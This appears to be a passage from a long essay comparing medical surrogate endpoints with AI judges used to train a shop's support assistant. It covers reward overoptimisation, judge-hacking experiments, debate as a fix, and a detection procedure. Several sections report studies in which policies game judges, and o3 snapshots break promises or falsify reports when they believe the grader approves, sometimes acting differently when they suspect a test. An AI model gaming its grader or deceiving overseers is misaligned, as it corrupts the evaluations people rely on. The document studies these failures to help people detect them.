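The drug raises the overall rate of suppression from 31% to 93%. Suppression also benefits patients, since the share with a good outcome would be 30 points higher if everyone had it than if no one did. Yet the drug lowers the share with a good outcome from 97.4% to 92.5%, even though it affects outcomes only through the heartbeat. It helps group B, which hardly needs suppression, and fails some of group A, which can't do without it. The shop would see the same pattern if its assistant learned to format answers about order tracking, which customers already understood, and got worse at disputed refunds.

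Here the shop has an advantage over doctors, who can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. The old and new assistants can answer the same message, and the panel can mark both replies. The shop can then check whether the panel's marks rose on the same messages as the score. It can't do the same for repeat contacts, because each customer receives only one of the replies.

Paired marks also help reveal cases that get worse while the average improves. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) constructs an example in which the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, a better surrogate worsens nobody's outcome, and the Prentice criterion holds. The average outcome improves by 3 points, but the treatment leaves 26.5% of people better off and 23.5% worse off. The paper's real example is warfarin, which prevents strokes in most patients but causes dangerous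 bleeding in some. If each assistant wrote several replies to each message, to average out chance differences, the shop could find the messages on which the new assistant is reliably worse.

### Conditions that exclude the paradox

Let μ₀(s) be the average quality of the old policy's outputs that score s, and let μ₁(s) be the same average for the new policy. Three conditions together guarantee that the new policy is no worse on average.

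1. At every score, the new policy's outputs are at least as good as the old policy's: μ₁(s) ≥ μ₀(s).
2. Average quality never falls as the score rises.
3. For every score s, the new policy has at least as large a share of outputs above s as the old one.

The argument goes from the old policy's average quality to the new policy's in two steps. The first step replaces the old policy's scores with the new policy's but keeps μ₀. Average quality can't fall, because scores have moved up and higher scores go with better quality (conditions 2 and 3). The second step replaces μ₀ with μ₁, and by condition 1 the average can't fall here either. In the example at the start of this section, the first step raises quality from 66% to 78%, but the second lowers it to 60% because condition 1 fails at both verdicts.

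Wang and Taylor proposed conditions of this kind in 2002, and Parast, Cai and Tian also needed such conditions for a method they published in 2024. Their method finds the probability that a random treated patient has a better outcome than a random control patient, counting ties as half, and subtracts the corresponding probability for the surrogate. In our example, the figures are 0.47 for quality and 0.60 for the verdict, a difference of −0.13. A surrogate passes if the difference is reliably close to zero. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to many trials. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers* (2026) restates the three conditions for surrogates that doctors measure repeatedly. A judge that scores each turn of a conversation would have to meet this stricter version,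 in which the conditions hold for every possible history of scores.

The shop can check condition 3 with scores alone by comparing the share of replies above each score from 0 to 9. It may find that the average rose but very low scores also became more common. Condition 2 also requires expert marks for the old policy, which the shop probably has. Condition 1 requires expert marks for the new policy, and with enough of those the shop could compare the two policies' quality directly. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) makes this point about drug trials. Researchers can test the full set of conditions only in an earlier study that measured the outcome, and the result applies to a new study only if the relation between surrogate and outcome has stayed the same.

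A failed condition doesn't prove harm either. If 85% of the new policy's passing outputs and 30% of its failing outputs were good, condition 1 would fail, but the share of good outputs would still rise from 66% to 74%.

Yin and colleagues found a test that can rule out the paradox for some medical surrogates without outcome data. They assume that the surrogate and outcome are both yes-or-no measures, that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, and that earlier research has established how much the surrogate affects the outcome. If that effect exceeds a threshold, the paradox can't occur. In the heartbeat example, the threshold is 37 points and the effect is 30, so the test correctly doesn't rule out the paradox. The test doesn't help with a judge because a judge's marks don't affect the outcome.

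### When the conditions may not quite hold

Since no one can check condition 1 without new outcomes, Hsiao and colleagues ask how badly it would have to fail for the treatment to be harmful. They fit a curve for each arm of an earlier study, showing the average outcome at each value of the surrogate. They then generate hundreds of random curves near the fitted ones, apply them to the surrogate values in the new study, and count how often the treatment comes out harmful. They call this share the resilience probability, a confusing name because a low value is reassuring.

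Their example uses two HIV trials that compared three drugs with two. The surrogate was the change in the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. The earlier trial measured both in 830 patients, but only cell counts were available for the 352 patients in the later trial. The estimated probability of harm was 1.4%. This estimate depends on how far the researchers chose to let the random curves stray from the fitted ones, and it is no longer reassuring if the curves can stray far enough. The amount of virus is also a surrogate for illness and death, so the calculation covers one link of a longer chain.

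In a simplified version for a pass-or-fail judge, suppose the shop knows the old policy's chances of 90% and 30%, and expects the new policy's chances to differ from them by random amounts with a standard deviation of σ points, independently for passes and fails. The predicted gain is still 12 points, but its standard deviation is σ × √(0.80² + 0.20²) = 0.82σ.

| Typical change in each chance (σ) | Probability that the new policy is worse |
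|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.2% |
| 10 points | 7% |
| 20 points | 23% |

The table assumes that quality at a given verdict is as likely to rise as to fall. That is optimistic for a policy trained on the judge's scores, since training favours replies that the judge overrates. If the shop expects quality at a given verdict to fall by 8 points on average, with σ at 10, the probability of harm increases from 7% to 31%.

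*A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) estimates σ from how much the curves varied between several earlier studies, so the researcher doesn't have to choose it. The shop could estimate σ the same way from the panel's marks in its six past runs. Like the threshold from those runs, the estimate would be rough and would hold only if the next run resembled them, so it would not account for a new trick in the seventh run.

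*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) plans for the worst case instead. Trials never show the same patient under both treatments, so the data fit many accounts of who benefits. The method rates a surrogate under the least favourable account that the analyst considers plausible, and the rating shrinks towards zero if the surrogate would mislead under any of the plausible accounts. As a result, the method sometimes discards a surrogate that would have predicted well. When the surrogate is an AI judge, marks on paired replies remove much of the ambiguity, and collecting them is probably less of a burden than discarding good judges.

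### Four treatments that improved the surrogate

People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. According to Fleming and Powers, doctors therefore gave more than a quarter of a million Americans a year encainide or flecainide, two drugs that suppress irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives by assigning 1,498 heart-attack patients to one of the drugs or a placebo (Lane and Tinker, 2017, *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*). The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but more patients died on them than on placebo, both from irregular rhythms and from other heart problems. Fleming and Powers write that the death rate tripled, while Healthy Skepticism says death was more than twice as likely. The drugs slow the electrical signal through the heart, which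 may allow it to circle back and set off a lethal rhythm.

Changing the type of drug did not solve the problem. A trial called SWORD tested d-sotalol, which acts on a different electrical current, in similar patients. Investigators stopped the trial early because 5.0% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 3.1% on placebo.

Torcetrapib raises high-density lipoprotein (HDL), the "good" cholesterol. In the ILLUMINATE trial, investigators added it to atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol-lowering statin. Fleming and Powers report that HDL rose substantially and that low-density lipoprotein, the harmful kind, fell further than with atorvastatin alone. But the investigators ended the trial early because more patients were dying on the combination. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, through a hormone system unrelated to cholesterol. Fleming and Powers blame "bridging", in which developers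 validate a surrogate on one class of drugs, here statins, and then rely on it for another.

Rosiglitazone lowers blood glucose in people with type 2 diabetes. Ciani, Manyara and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, report that American and European regulators approved it in 1999 and 2000 after short trials had shown this effect. A later trial, RECORD, followed 4,447 patients for six years and found that adding rosiglitazone did not reduce deaths and hospital stays from cardiovascular disease. More patients taking it went into hospital with heart failure, and heart attacks may also have been more common. The reversal is less clear than in CAST, because RECORD's main measure showed a lack of benefit, not harm.

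Fleming and Powers list the surrogate in that case, long-term blood glucose, as validated for damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys, but that evidence does not cover the heart. Hsiao and colleagues recall that another glucose-lowering drug, empagliflozin (sold as Jardiance), won approval on the same surrogate, and that results two years later showed it reduced cardiovascular deaths.

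The fourth treatment, a drug called 546C88, acted within days. It was tested in septic shock, in which an infection causes a dangerous drop in blood pressure, partly because the body produces too much nitric oxide, which widens blood vessels. The drug blocks the enzyme that makes nitric oxide. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* (Verghis, Blackwood and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a double-blind trial, shock had resolved in more of the treated patients after 72 hours, but more of them died. Nitric oxide has other functions in the body, and blocking its production may have done damage that the recovery from shock did not reflect, though this mechanism is less certain than torcetrapib's.

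### Fleming and DeMets's mechanisms, applied to a judge

*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) sorts the failures of surrogates into four mechanisms. Each suggests a question to ask about an AI judge.

| Mechanism | Clinical example | Question about the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate is not on the path from disease to outcome | Raising a pregnant woman's CD4 count to protect her baby from HIV | Which features earn a pass only because good replies usually have them? |
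| The treatment acts on one of several paths, and the surrogate reflects only that one | Whooping-cough vaccines | Which parts of the customer's problem do the grading instructions leave out? |
| The treatment works along a path that the surrogate misses | Interferon for an immune disorder | Which real improvements would leave the score unchanged? |
| The treatment has effects outside the disease process | CAST, torcetrapib, rosiglitazone and probably 546C88 | What could training change that the judge does not see? |

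The examples for the first three come from Fleming and Powers. Women with low CD4 counts are more likely to pass HIV to their babies, but only because having more virus in the blood causes both. A drug that raised the count late in pregnancy without reducing the virus would not protect the baby. For a support assistant, the equivalents of the CD4 count might be an apology, a quoted order number or a numbered list of steps. The shop can add these to replies that the panel has marked unresolved and see whether the judge changes its verdict.

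A Swedish trial compared two whooping-cough vaccines. One produced higher levels of both antibodies that researchers considered the leading markers of protection, but it prevented 58% of cases while the other prevented 85%. The more effective vaccine probably worked by provoking immune responses to additional parts of the bacterium. A rubric with two criteria can mislead in the same way if one policy scores higher on both but the other is better at something the rubric omits.

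A measure can also miss a real benefit, as it would have with interferon. In patients with chronic granulomatous disease, whose white blood cells can't kill certain bacteria, the drug cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on bacterial killing in the laboratory. Investigators had seriously considered using bacterial killing as the trial's main measure, and if they had, they would have concluded that the drug did not work. Similarly, a shop that dropped every assistant whose score didn't improve could lose a good one.

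All four treatments in the previous part seem to be mainly examples of the last mechanism. Torcetrapib may also be an example of the first, if raising HDL does not itself protect the heart, but we can't tell from the trial because the drug also raised blood pressure. Four famous cases can't establish how common each mechanism is, but they suggest where to look first, and each makes the last question more specific.

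CAST is a reason to ask whether training could make rare serious errors more common while reducing frequent minor ones. Suppose the new assistant makes fewer small mistakes, but the share of replies that give dangerous advice about a faulty appliance rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The pass rate would improve. A panel that marked 200 random replies would have a 37% chance of seeing no dangerous ones. The shop should therefore search for them, for example by sending the panel every reply that mentions heat, gas or electricity.

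We can learn from torcetrapib to ask whether the evidence for the judge comes from the same kind of change as the one being evaluated, and from rosiglitazone to check every outcome that matters to the shop. A judge may predict repeat contacts well and still miss refunds that break the shop's rules, so the shop should count those refunds directly.

Another of Fleming and Powers's examples, like the septic shock trial, raises the question of when to measure. The clot-dissolving drug reteplase restored normal blood flow in more heart-attack patients than alteplase did, both at 60 minutes (51% against 37%) and at 90 minutes (60% against 45%). In a trial of 15,000 patients, however, deaths within 30 days were slightly higher with reteplase (7.43% against 7.22%). When researchers went back to the first trial, they found that reteplase had been behind at 30 minutes (27% against 39%). The shop's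 judge marks each reply as soon as the assistant has written it, so an assistant that offers every annoyed customer a voucher may score very well and still leave the fault in the product unrepaired.

The same questions apply to the shop's target outcome, which is that a customer doesn't write in again within seven days. The problem may be solved, or the customer may have given up. If training made the assistant more tiresome to use, the small judge's score could improve and repeat contacts could fall while fewer problems got solved. Phoning a small random sample of customers who didn't write in again would reveal this.

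Such a list can never be complete. Fleming and Powers doubt that researchers often understand a disease and a drug well enough to rule out unintended effects by reasoning. They put more trust in large collections of trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. The same is probably true of training runs. The list is most useful for deciding what else to measure.

### The case for surrogates

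Writers on surrogates choose the famous failures for their drama, so those cases don't show how often a surrogate improves while the outcome gets worse. Exaggerated benefits may well be a more common problem. Ciani and colleagues cite a comparison in which trials with a surrogate as their main measure overestimated benefits by 46% (95% interval 5% to 104%) relative to trials that measured outcomes important to patients.

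Blood pressure is a well-supported surrogate, though matching the evidence for it would be expensive. When the FDA's advisers reviewed it in 2005, they had studies with about 500,000 patients in total and considered several classes of drugs separately, in case some had side effects that others lacked. Fleming and Powers report that effects on blood pressure predicted effects on strokes very well, heart attacks and deaths less well, and heart failure poorly.

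Regulators have also long accepted the amount of HIV in the blood as a stand-in for whether a patient develops AIDS. In 2012, Fleming and Powers were more cautious, rating large and lasting reductions as only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, and only in some settings. But the infection was fatal, and few people would have asked patients to wait for stronger evidence.

Hsiao and Parast write that the FDA first approved imatinib, a leukaemia drug, because it improved patients' blood counts and reduced the number of cells with abnormal chromosomes. Longer studies then confirmed that it extended patients' lives. If the FDA had waited for those studies, some patients would have died waiting for an effective drug that already existed.

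A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a drug that looks good on the surrogate is harmful with probability p. If it works, it saves B lives for each year of earlier use, and if it is harmful it costs H lives a year until a longer trial reveals the harm. Early approval saves lives on average when

p < B / (B + H)

If a harmful drug kills as many people as a good one saves, early approval is worthwhile as long as the risk that the drug is harmful is below 50%. If it kills three times as many, the limit is 25%. The calculation assumes that someone runs the longer trial. It also counts only lives, and Fleming and Powers point out that relying on surrogates makes trials smaller and shorter, so doctors learn less about both side effects and benefits.

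The argument for early approval is much weaker for the shop. Its outcome takes seven days to observe, and a month's trial on half of its customers delays a good assistant for the other half by only a month. A company that trains a tutor for schoolchildren has a better case for early approval because the outcome may take years to observe, but any harm the tutor did would also take years to notice.

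## Test the judge on policies trained against it

A policy in training writes more of whatever the judge wrongly passes, so an unchanged judge makes more mistakes as training goes on. Torcetrapib and the other drugs that improved a surrogate while harming patients did not adapt to the tests that misled their developers, because the molecule stayed the same throughout each trial.

Drug companies also select on surrogates when they screen many compounds in the laboratory and develop the ones that do best. The compounds that reach patients therefore probably look somewhat better on those measures than they are. But this selection is weaker than training against a judge, because the number of compounds is limited and the molecule is fixed before the trial that measures the outcome begins. One training run would adjust the shop's assistant to the judge about 1,200 times.

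Panel marks on the old assistant's replies therefore show how accurate the judge is before any training against it. The shop also needs to know how accurate the judge is on replies from a policy that has been trained against it for a full run.

### How quality changes as training continues

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements in an experiment where a large "gold" reward model defined true quality. They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in nats. The divergence is zero when the two policies write the same outputs with the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. For best-of-n selection, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so taking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 nats.

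With d for the square root of the divergence, they found that true quality followed

best-of-n: R = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β log d)

where R is the gain over the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Under best-of-n, true quality peaks at 6.25 nats with a gain of 1.25, and at 25 nats the whole gain has gone. The smaller reward model's own score goes on rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on 60,000, so it was a real prediction.

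Since quality fell, some of the reward model's errors must have been concentrated in the outputs that optimisation favours. Random error alone would have made the gain in quality smaller, but wouldn't have turned it into a loss. Suppose a score is quality plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and the noise varies as much as quality does. Then half of any gain in the score is real, however hard one selects.

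Larger reward models and more training data both raised true quality. A larger policy (6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion) did not overoptimise noticeably more, which surprised the researchers.

Aouad and colleagues have since worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. In their model, the gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. This is because a set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, so a policy that learns from them can do no better than pick the best of 2M random draws, and the best draw improves slowly as draws are added. By their upper bound, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the largest possible gain by less than 40%. The formula fitted their experiments closely (R² of 0.97 to 0.99). A team that trains its own reward model therefore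 can't expect more labels alone to make long training runs safe.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose a judge scores replies from 0 to 9. It scores every ordinary reply correctly, and the best of these deserve 8. But one in a thousand of the old assistant's replies is of a peculiar kind that the judge scores 9 even though it is worth 0 to the customer. The judge's average error on the old assistant's replies is only 0.009 points. Yet the policy with the highest possible score writes nothing but the peculiar replies. Its quality is 0 when it could have been 8, so its regret is the difference, 8 points.

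If the peculiar replies were a thousand times rarer, the average error would be a thousand times smaller, but the regret would still be 8. The average weights each reply by how often the old policy produced it, and optimisation changes those frequencies. So no average error above zero guarantees low regret once a policy has been optimised without limit.

The rarity does help when optimisation is limited.

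| Peculiar replies from the old assistant | Average error (points) | Chance that one is among 10 samples | Chance that one is among 1,000 samples | Divergence needed to write nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 | 1% | 63% | 6.9 nats |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000009 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 13.8 nats |

A policy held to 2 nats could write peculiar replies at most 39% of the time in the first case and 18% in the second. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses the same weakness to prove a lower bound on the regret of best-of-n selection. This regret comes from answers that are rare under the starting policy and appear only when n is large.

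The harm from optimising against a judge depends on the judge's largest errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the reward as true value plus an error. If extreme errors are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no gain in true value, even under a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If extreme errors are very rare and unrelated to true value, optimisation raises true value. A pass-or-fail judge fits neither case. Its errors can't be extreme, but they do depend on true value, since it can only overrate a bad reply.

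Two 2026 papers prove worst-case results. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* proves that any misspecification, however slight, leaves room for a catastrophic proxy. The paper notes that the proxy in its proof is not very natural, and that the theorem does not show how often training would produce a catastrophic one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy give conditions under which a highly capable system pursuing a fixed objective provably ends in catastrophe, while random behaviour is safe. Under those conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount gives good results.

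More ordinary failures are easy to produce. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour. The shop's 90% agreement is much the same evidence. They then optimised such proxies in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-glucose control, and in language-model training. Each time, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below the base policy's.

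Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising chi-squared divergence, which grows faster than KL divergence when a policy shifts towards outputs the base policy rarely produced. In the table above, when peculiar replies become a thousand times rarer under the base policy, the KL divergence of a policy that writes only those replies doubles from 6.9 to 13.8, while its chi-squared divergence rises from 999 to 999,999. They also prove that the chi-squared penalty guarantees some improvement in the true reward, and that the penalty can be weaker when the proxy correlates better with the true reward.

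### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The reward came from a judge that saw the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer, and decided whether the final answer was right. Wang paired the smaller policy with each of seven judges and the larger with each of five, for twelve policy-judge pairs. The problems have known answers, so Wang could check the judges' verdicts on 200 problems kept out of training.

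Averaged over repeated runs, no pair gained more than 0.04 in accuracy at any point. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all eleven pairs for which Wang recorded it. The table shows results for the smaller policy, which started with an accuracy of 0.33. The second column gives the chance that, before training, the judge scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The last column gives the rise in the judge's acceptance of wrong answers as a share of the largest possible rise.

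| Judge | Skill before training | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | Share fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 0.68 to 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 0.57 to 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.76 | 0.60 to 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.84 | 0.60 to 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
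| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.76 | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.83 | 0.59 to 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.85 |

Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less, though for OLMo the interval touches zero. Across families, size predicted the share fooled poorly, since it ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Skill before training was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of −0.69 with the share fooled over all twelve pairs (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). But the shares for the two judges with a skill of 0.84 were 0.82 and 0.67, so a static test leaves a lot of uncertainty about how often a trained policy will fool a judge.

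Across the eleven pairs with both figures, the correlation between the change in acceptance and the change in accuracy is about −0.7. Accuracy usually fell most where acceptance rose most. This is a reason not to choose a judge because its scores rise more during training.

Under the Qwen judge with 3 billion parameters, the fooled share passed one half after only about 26 steps, or some 1,700 graded answers. The wrong answers looked ordinary. In one that the strongest judge accepted, the policy was counting the pictures drawn by three children and got every step right except the last, where it added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31.

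As a control, Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 (0.013 to 0.096), so its lack of progress under the judges was due to the judges. The smaller policy gained only 0.022 (−0.015 to 0.059) and may have been unable to improve much under any reward in so short a run. The lack of improvement in the table is therefore not good evidence against the judges, but the steep falls probably are, because accuracy hardly changed in the control.

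Wang also found that rising accuracy during training can be misleading. In most pairs, the answers that the policy wrote during training became more accurate. With the smaller policy and the 3-billion Qwen judge, accuracy rose from 0.24 to a peak of 0.39. During training, a policy samples its answers with some randomness. At step 50, accuracy on the held-out problems had risen by 0.13 when the policy sampled in this way, but by only 0.004 when it always chose the most likely next word. The policy had learned to give the answers it already favoured more consistently, without getting better at mathematics.

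The experiment used small models and a single kind of task. The judges gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first, each pair had two to four runs, and Wang applied no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Larger judges that reason may do much better. The experiment is most useful as an example of how to run such a test.

### Weaker judges, and two attempts at a repair

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a policy with 4 billion parameters judge its own answers to the same kind of problem and trained it to prefer the ones it accepted. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the policy answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so it can reach 80 points for a policy that is right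 20% of the time. When Zhou let the policy reason, it was right about 80% of the time and the gap was about 10 points. By the same rule, the shop's judge could overrate an assistant that solves 62% of problems by at most 38 points.

The errors also fooled judges that had taken no part in the training, including some larger ones. Zhou found one effective change, which was to make the judge work out and commit to its own answer before using the policy's. This cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. The method relies on the judge being able to solve the problem and on answers that either match or don't, unlike replies to an angry customer, where two good ones may have hardly a sentence in common.

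Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a fix that makes the judge's task easier. They trained a policy, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on competition mathematics and used the weaker Flash Lite as the judge, much like using last year's model to supervise this year's. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. In the debate version, a second copy of the policy criticised each solution before the judge decided, and this second copy earned whatever reward the first lost.

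| Training reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which matters more because a team without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

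In early debate trials with no word limit on the critic, the critic won nearly every time by writing at length, which impressed the judge. The researchers think the players will fool the judge by default unless somebody restricts them. They mention a concurrent study with a similar setup in which debate raised accuracy but reward hacking got worse. All of these results are in mathematics, where a sound objection is easier to recognise than in most subjects.

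A frozen judge's behavior can change even though its parameters don't. In their baseline run, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial as the policy learned to tailor its writing to the judge, so error rates measured before training no longer applied.

Researchers disagree about why some judges fail sooner than others. Kenton and colleagues describe reward hacking as worst when the judge is weaker than the policy, and they found that weakening the judge further sped it up. Wang tested whether the gap between judge and policy matters or just the judge's ability. In two comparisons chosen in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its policy failed sooner, about 3.5 times sooner in one of them, which is evidence against the gap as the explanation. But twelve pairs were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Until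 someone settles this, the shop shouldn't assume that its judge is safe because it is a better model than the assistant.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

A judge may have dozens of flaws, and it would help to know which of them training will reach. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simple score for each kind of bad answer, called its exposure:

exposure = how often the starting policy writes it × how often the judge accepts it

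Suppose the shop's old assistant gives one kind of bad reply once in a thousand replies, and the judge passes 90% of these. It gives a second kind once in a hundred, and the judge passes 30% of those. With a batch of 1,024 replies per training step, the judge wrongly passes about 0.9 replies of the first kind and 3.1 of the second at each step. The assistant should therefore learn to give the second kind first, although the judge is much better at catching it.

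In 12 training runs where the policy came to exploit a flaw, the first flaw it exploited always had the highest exposure. Only six of these flaws were also the ones the judge accepted most readily. Lyu and colleagues also tested how well different measures separate the flaws that policies exploited from those they didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Exposure scored 0.974, the judge's acceptance rate alone scored 0.937, and the judge's overall accuracy scored 0.379, which is worse than guessing. For example, on hard problems, policies exploited a judge with an accuracy of 0.979 in all three runs, but exploited a judge with an accuracy of 0.933 in only one.

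Every such case occurred on hard problems. The calculation in the first section would give +2.65 to a single pass among eight answers to a prompt, but only +0.38 to each pass if seven of the eight passed. An undeserved pass on a hard problem can therefore change the policy about seven times as much as one on an easy problem.

The shop can measure exposure without listing flaws in advance. It can take the old assistant's replies that the judge passed and the panel failed, sort them by type of flaw, and count each type. The most common type is the most likely to grow. In the shop's first table, the judge wrongly passed 10 of the old assistant's 200 replies, so the shop would have 10 replies to sort, but a flaw that appears once in a thousand replies would probably not be among them.

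The experiment was somewhat artificial. The starting policy almost never showed any of the 14 flaws under study (19 in 174,760 responses), so the researchers added examples to its earlier training to make the flaws more common. The score predicts only which flaw takes over first, and in several runs another flaw that the judge accepted more often took over later. The score also doesn't cover flaws that the policy develops during training.

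### When the policy learns who is grading

So far the policy has drifted towards whatever the judge rewards without needing to know that a judge exists. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for a more deliberate behaviour, called reward-seeking, in which a model forms a belief about what its grader rewards and acts on it. Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a model trying to satisfy its grader and one trying to do what its developers intended will behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

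To separate the two, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while the company's leaders insist on honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool on a coding task that it could finish only with that tool. If the copies behave differently, their beliefs about who wants what must be affecting their choice, and the direction of the difference shows whether the grader's or the leaders' wishes count for more.

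The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The early snapshot was 16 points more likely to break a promise when it expected the grader to approve, and the late one was 78 points more likely. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result. On harmless matters of coding style, the late snapshots also sided with the grader more than the early ones on average, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tasks. The method wrongly pointed to the grader on three of four tasks when the researchers tried it on a model they had trained to please users.

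Test results can mislead even when the judge, or the human panel, is right about every reply, because the policy may behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised the experiment as a test. One chose the users' preference over the grader's because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. A good result is then evidence of what the model does when it suspects a test. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), recommends checking snapshots during training as well as the finished model.

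Medicine seems to have no close counterpart to this, because a drug can't learn when it will be measured. A patient who takes blood-pressure tablets only in the week before each appointment would have good readings and remain at risk of a stroke, but he could do that with any drug. The remedy for him, unannounced readings at home, applies here too. The shop should draw its test messages from real traffic, remove anything that marks them as a test, and have the panel also grade some replies that went to customers.

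### A procedure for the shop

The shop should treat a training run as the thing it is testing, and decide on the following before the run starts.

1. **Sort the old assistant's undeserved passes by type.** This gives a list of what to watch for.
2. **Save copies of the assistant throughout the run.** Several should come from early on, since Wang's policies had fooled some judges within 20 to 50 steps.
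3. **Have every copy answer the same messages.** The messages must not be in the training data, and the assistant should write its replies with the settings it will use for customers.
4. **Have the judge and the panel mark all of these replies.** The panel should receive them in random order, without knowing which copy wrote which.
5. **Plot both scores against the training step.**
6. **Train a second assistant on the target outcome itself**, wherever that is possible, with everything else the same.

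With 300 messages and five copies, the panel's marks would cost $15,000. They might look like this.

| Training step | Resolved, according to the judge | Resolved, according to the panel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 0 |
| 100 | 64% | 64% | 0 |
| 300 | 67% | 65% | 2 |
| 600 | 69% | 64% | 5 |
| 1,200 | 70% | 62% | 8 |

The first and last rows match the shop's earlier marks, but the rows in between suggest that the judge was useful for the first few hundred steps, and that the assistant was better at step 300 than the version the shop was about to release.

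These results only suggest which copy is best. If the panel's verdict changes on a fifth of the messages between two copies, the difference in quality has a margin of about ±5 points, so a rise from 62% to 65% could easily be chance. Confirming that rise would take about 1,700 messages for each of the two copies, and the marks would cost $35,000. The final gap of 8 points is already clear, with a margin of about ±3.5. A modest budget is therefore enough to show that the judge is no longer trustworthy, but finding the best copy takes a larger one.

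The sixth step is the hardest for the shop, because having the panel supply the reward for a full run would cost $12 million. For some messages, though, a program can check the facts, such as whether a parcel has left the warehouse and whether the assistant's reply gives the correct date. The shop could train one assistant on the judge's scores for these messages and another on the program's results. If only the second improves, the problem is the judge. If neither improves, the problem is the assistant or the training recipe, as it may have been with Wang's smaller policy, and replacing the judge won't help. If both improve equally, the judge is good enough for questions about parcels. That result would be weaker evidence that the judge is good enough for disputed refunds, where the truth is harder to establish and the judge probably makes more mistakes.

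After fixing a flaw in the judge, a team needs another run and another set of panel marks, because the old plots don't apply to the repaired judge. Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that a policy had exploited and repeated the run. They did this for two runs, and each time the policy exploited a different flaw, starting only 10 steps later in one and 20 in the other.

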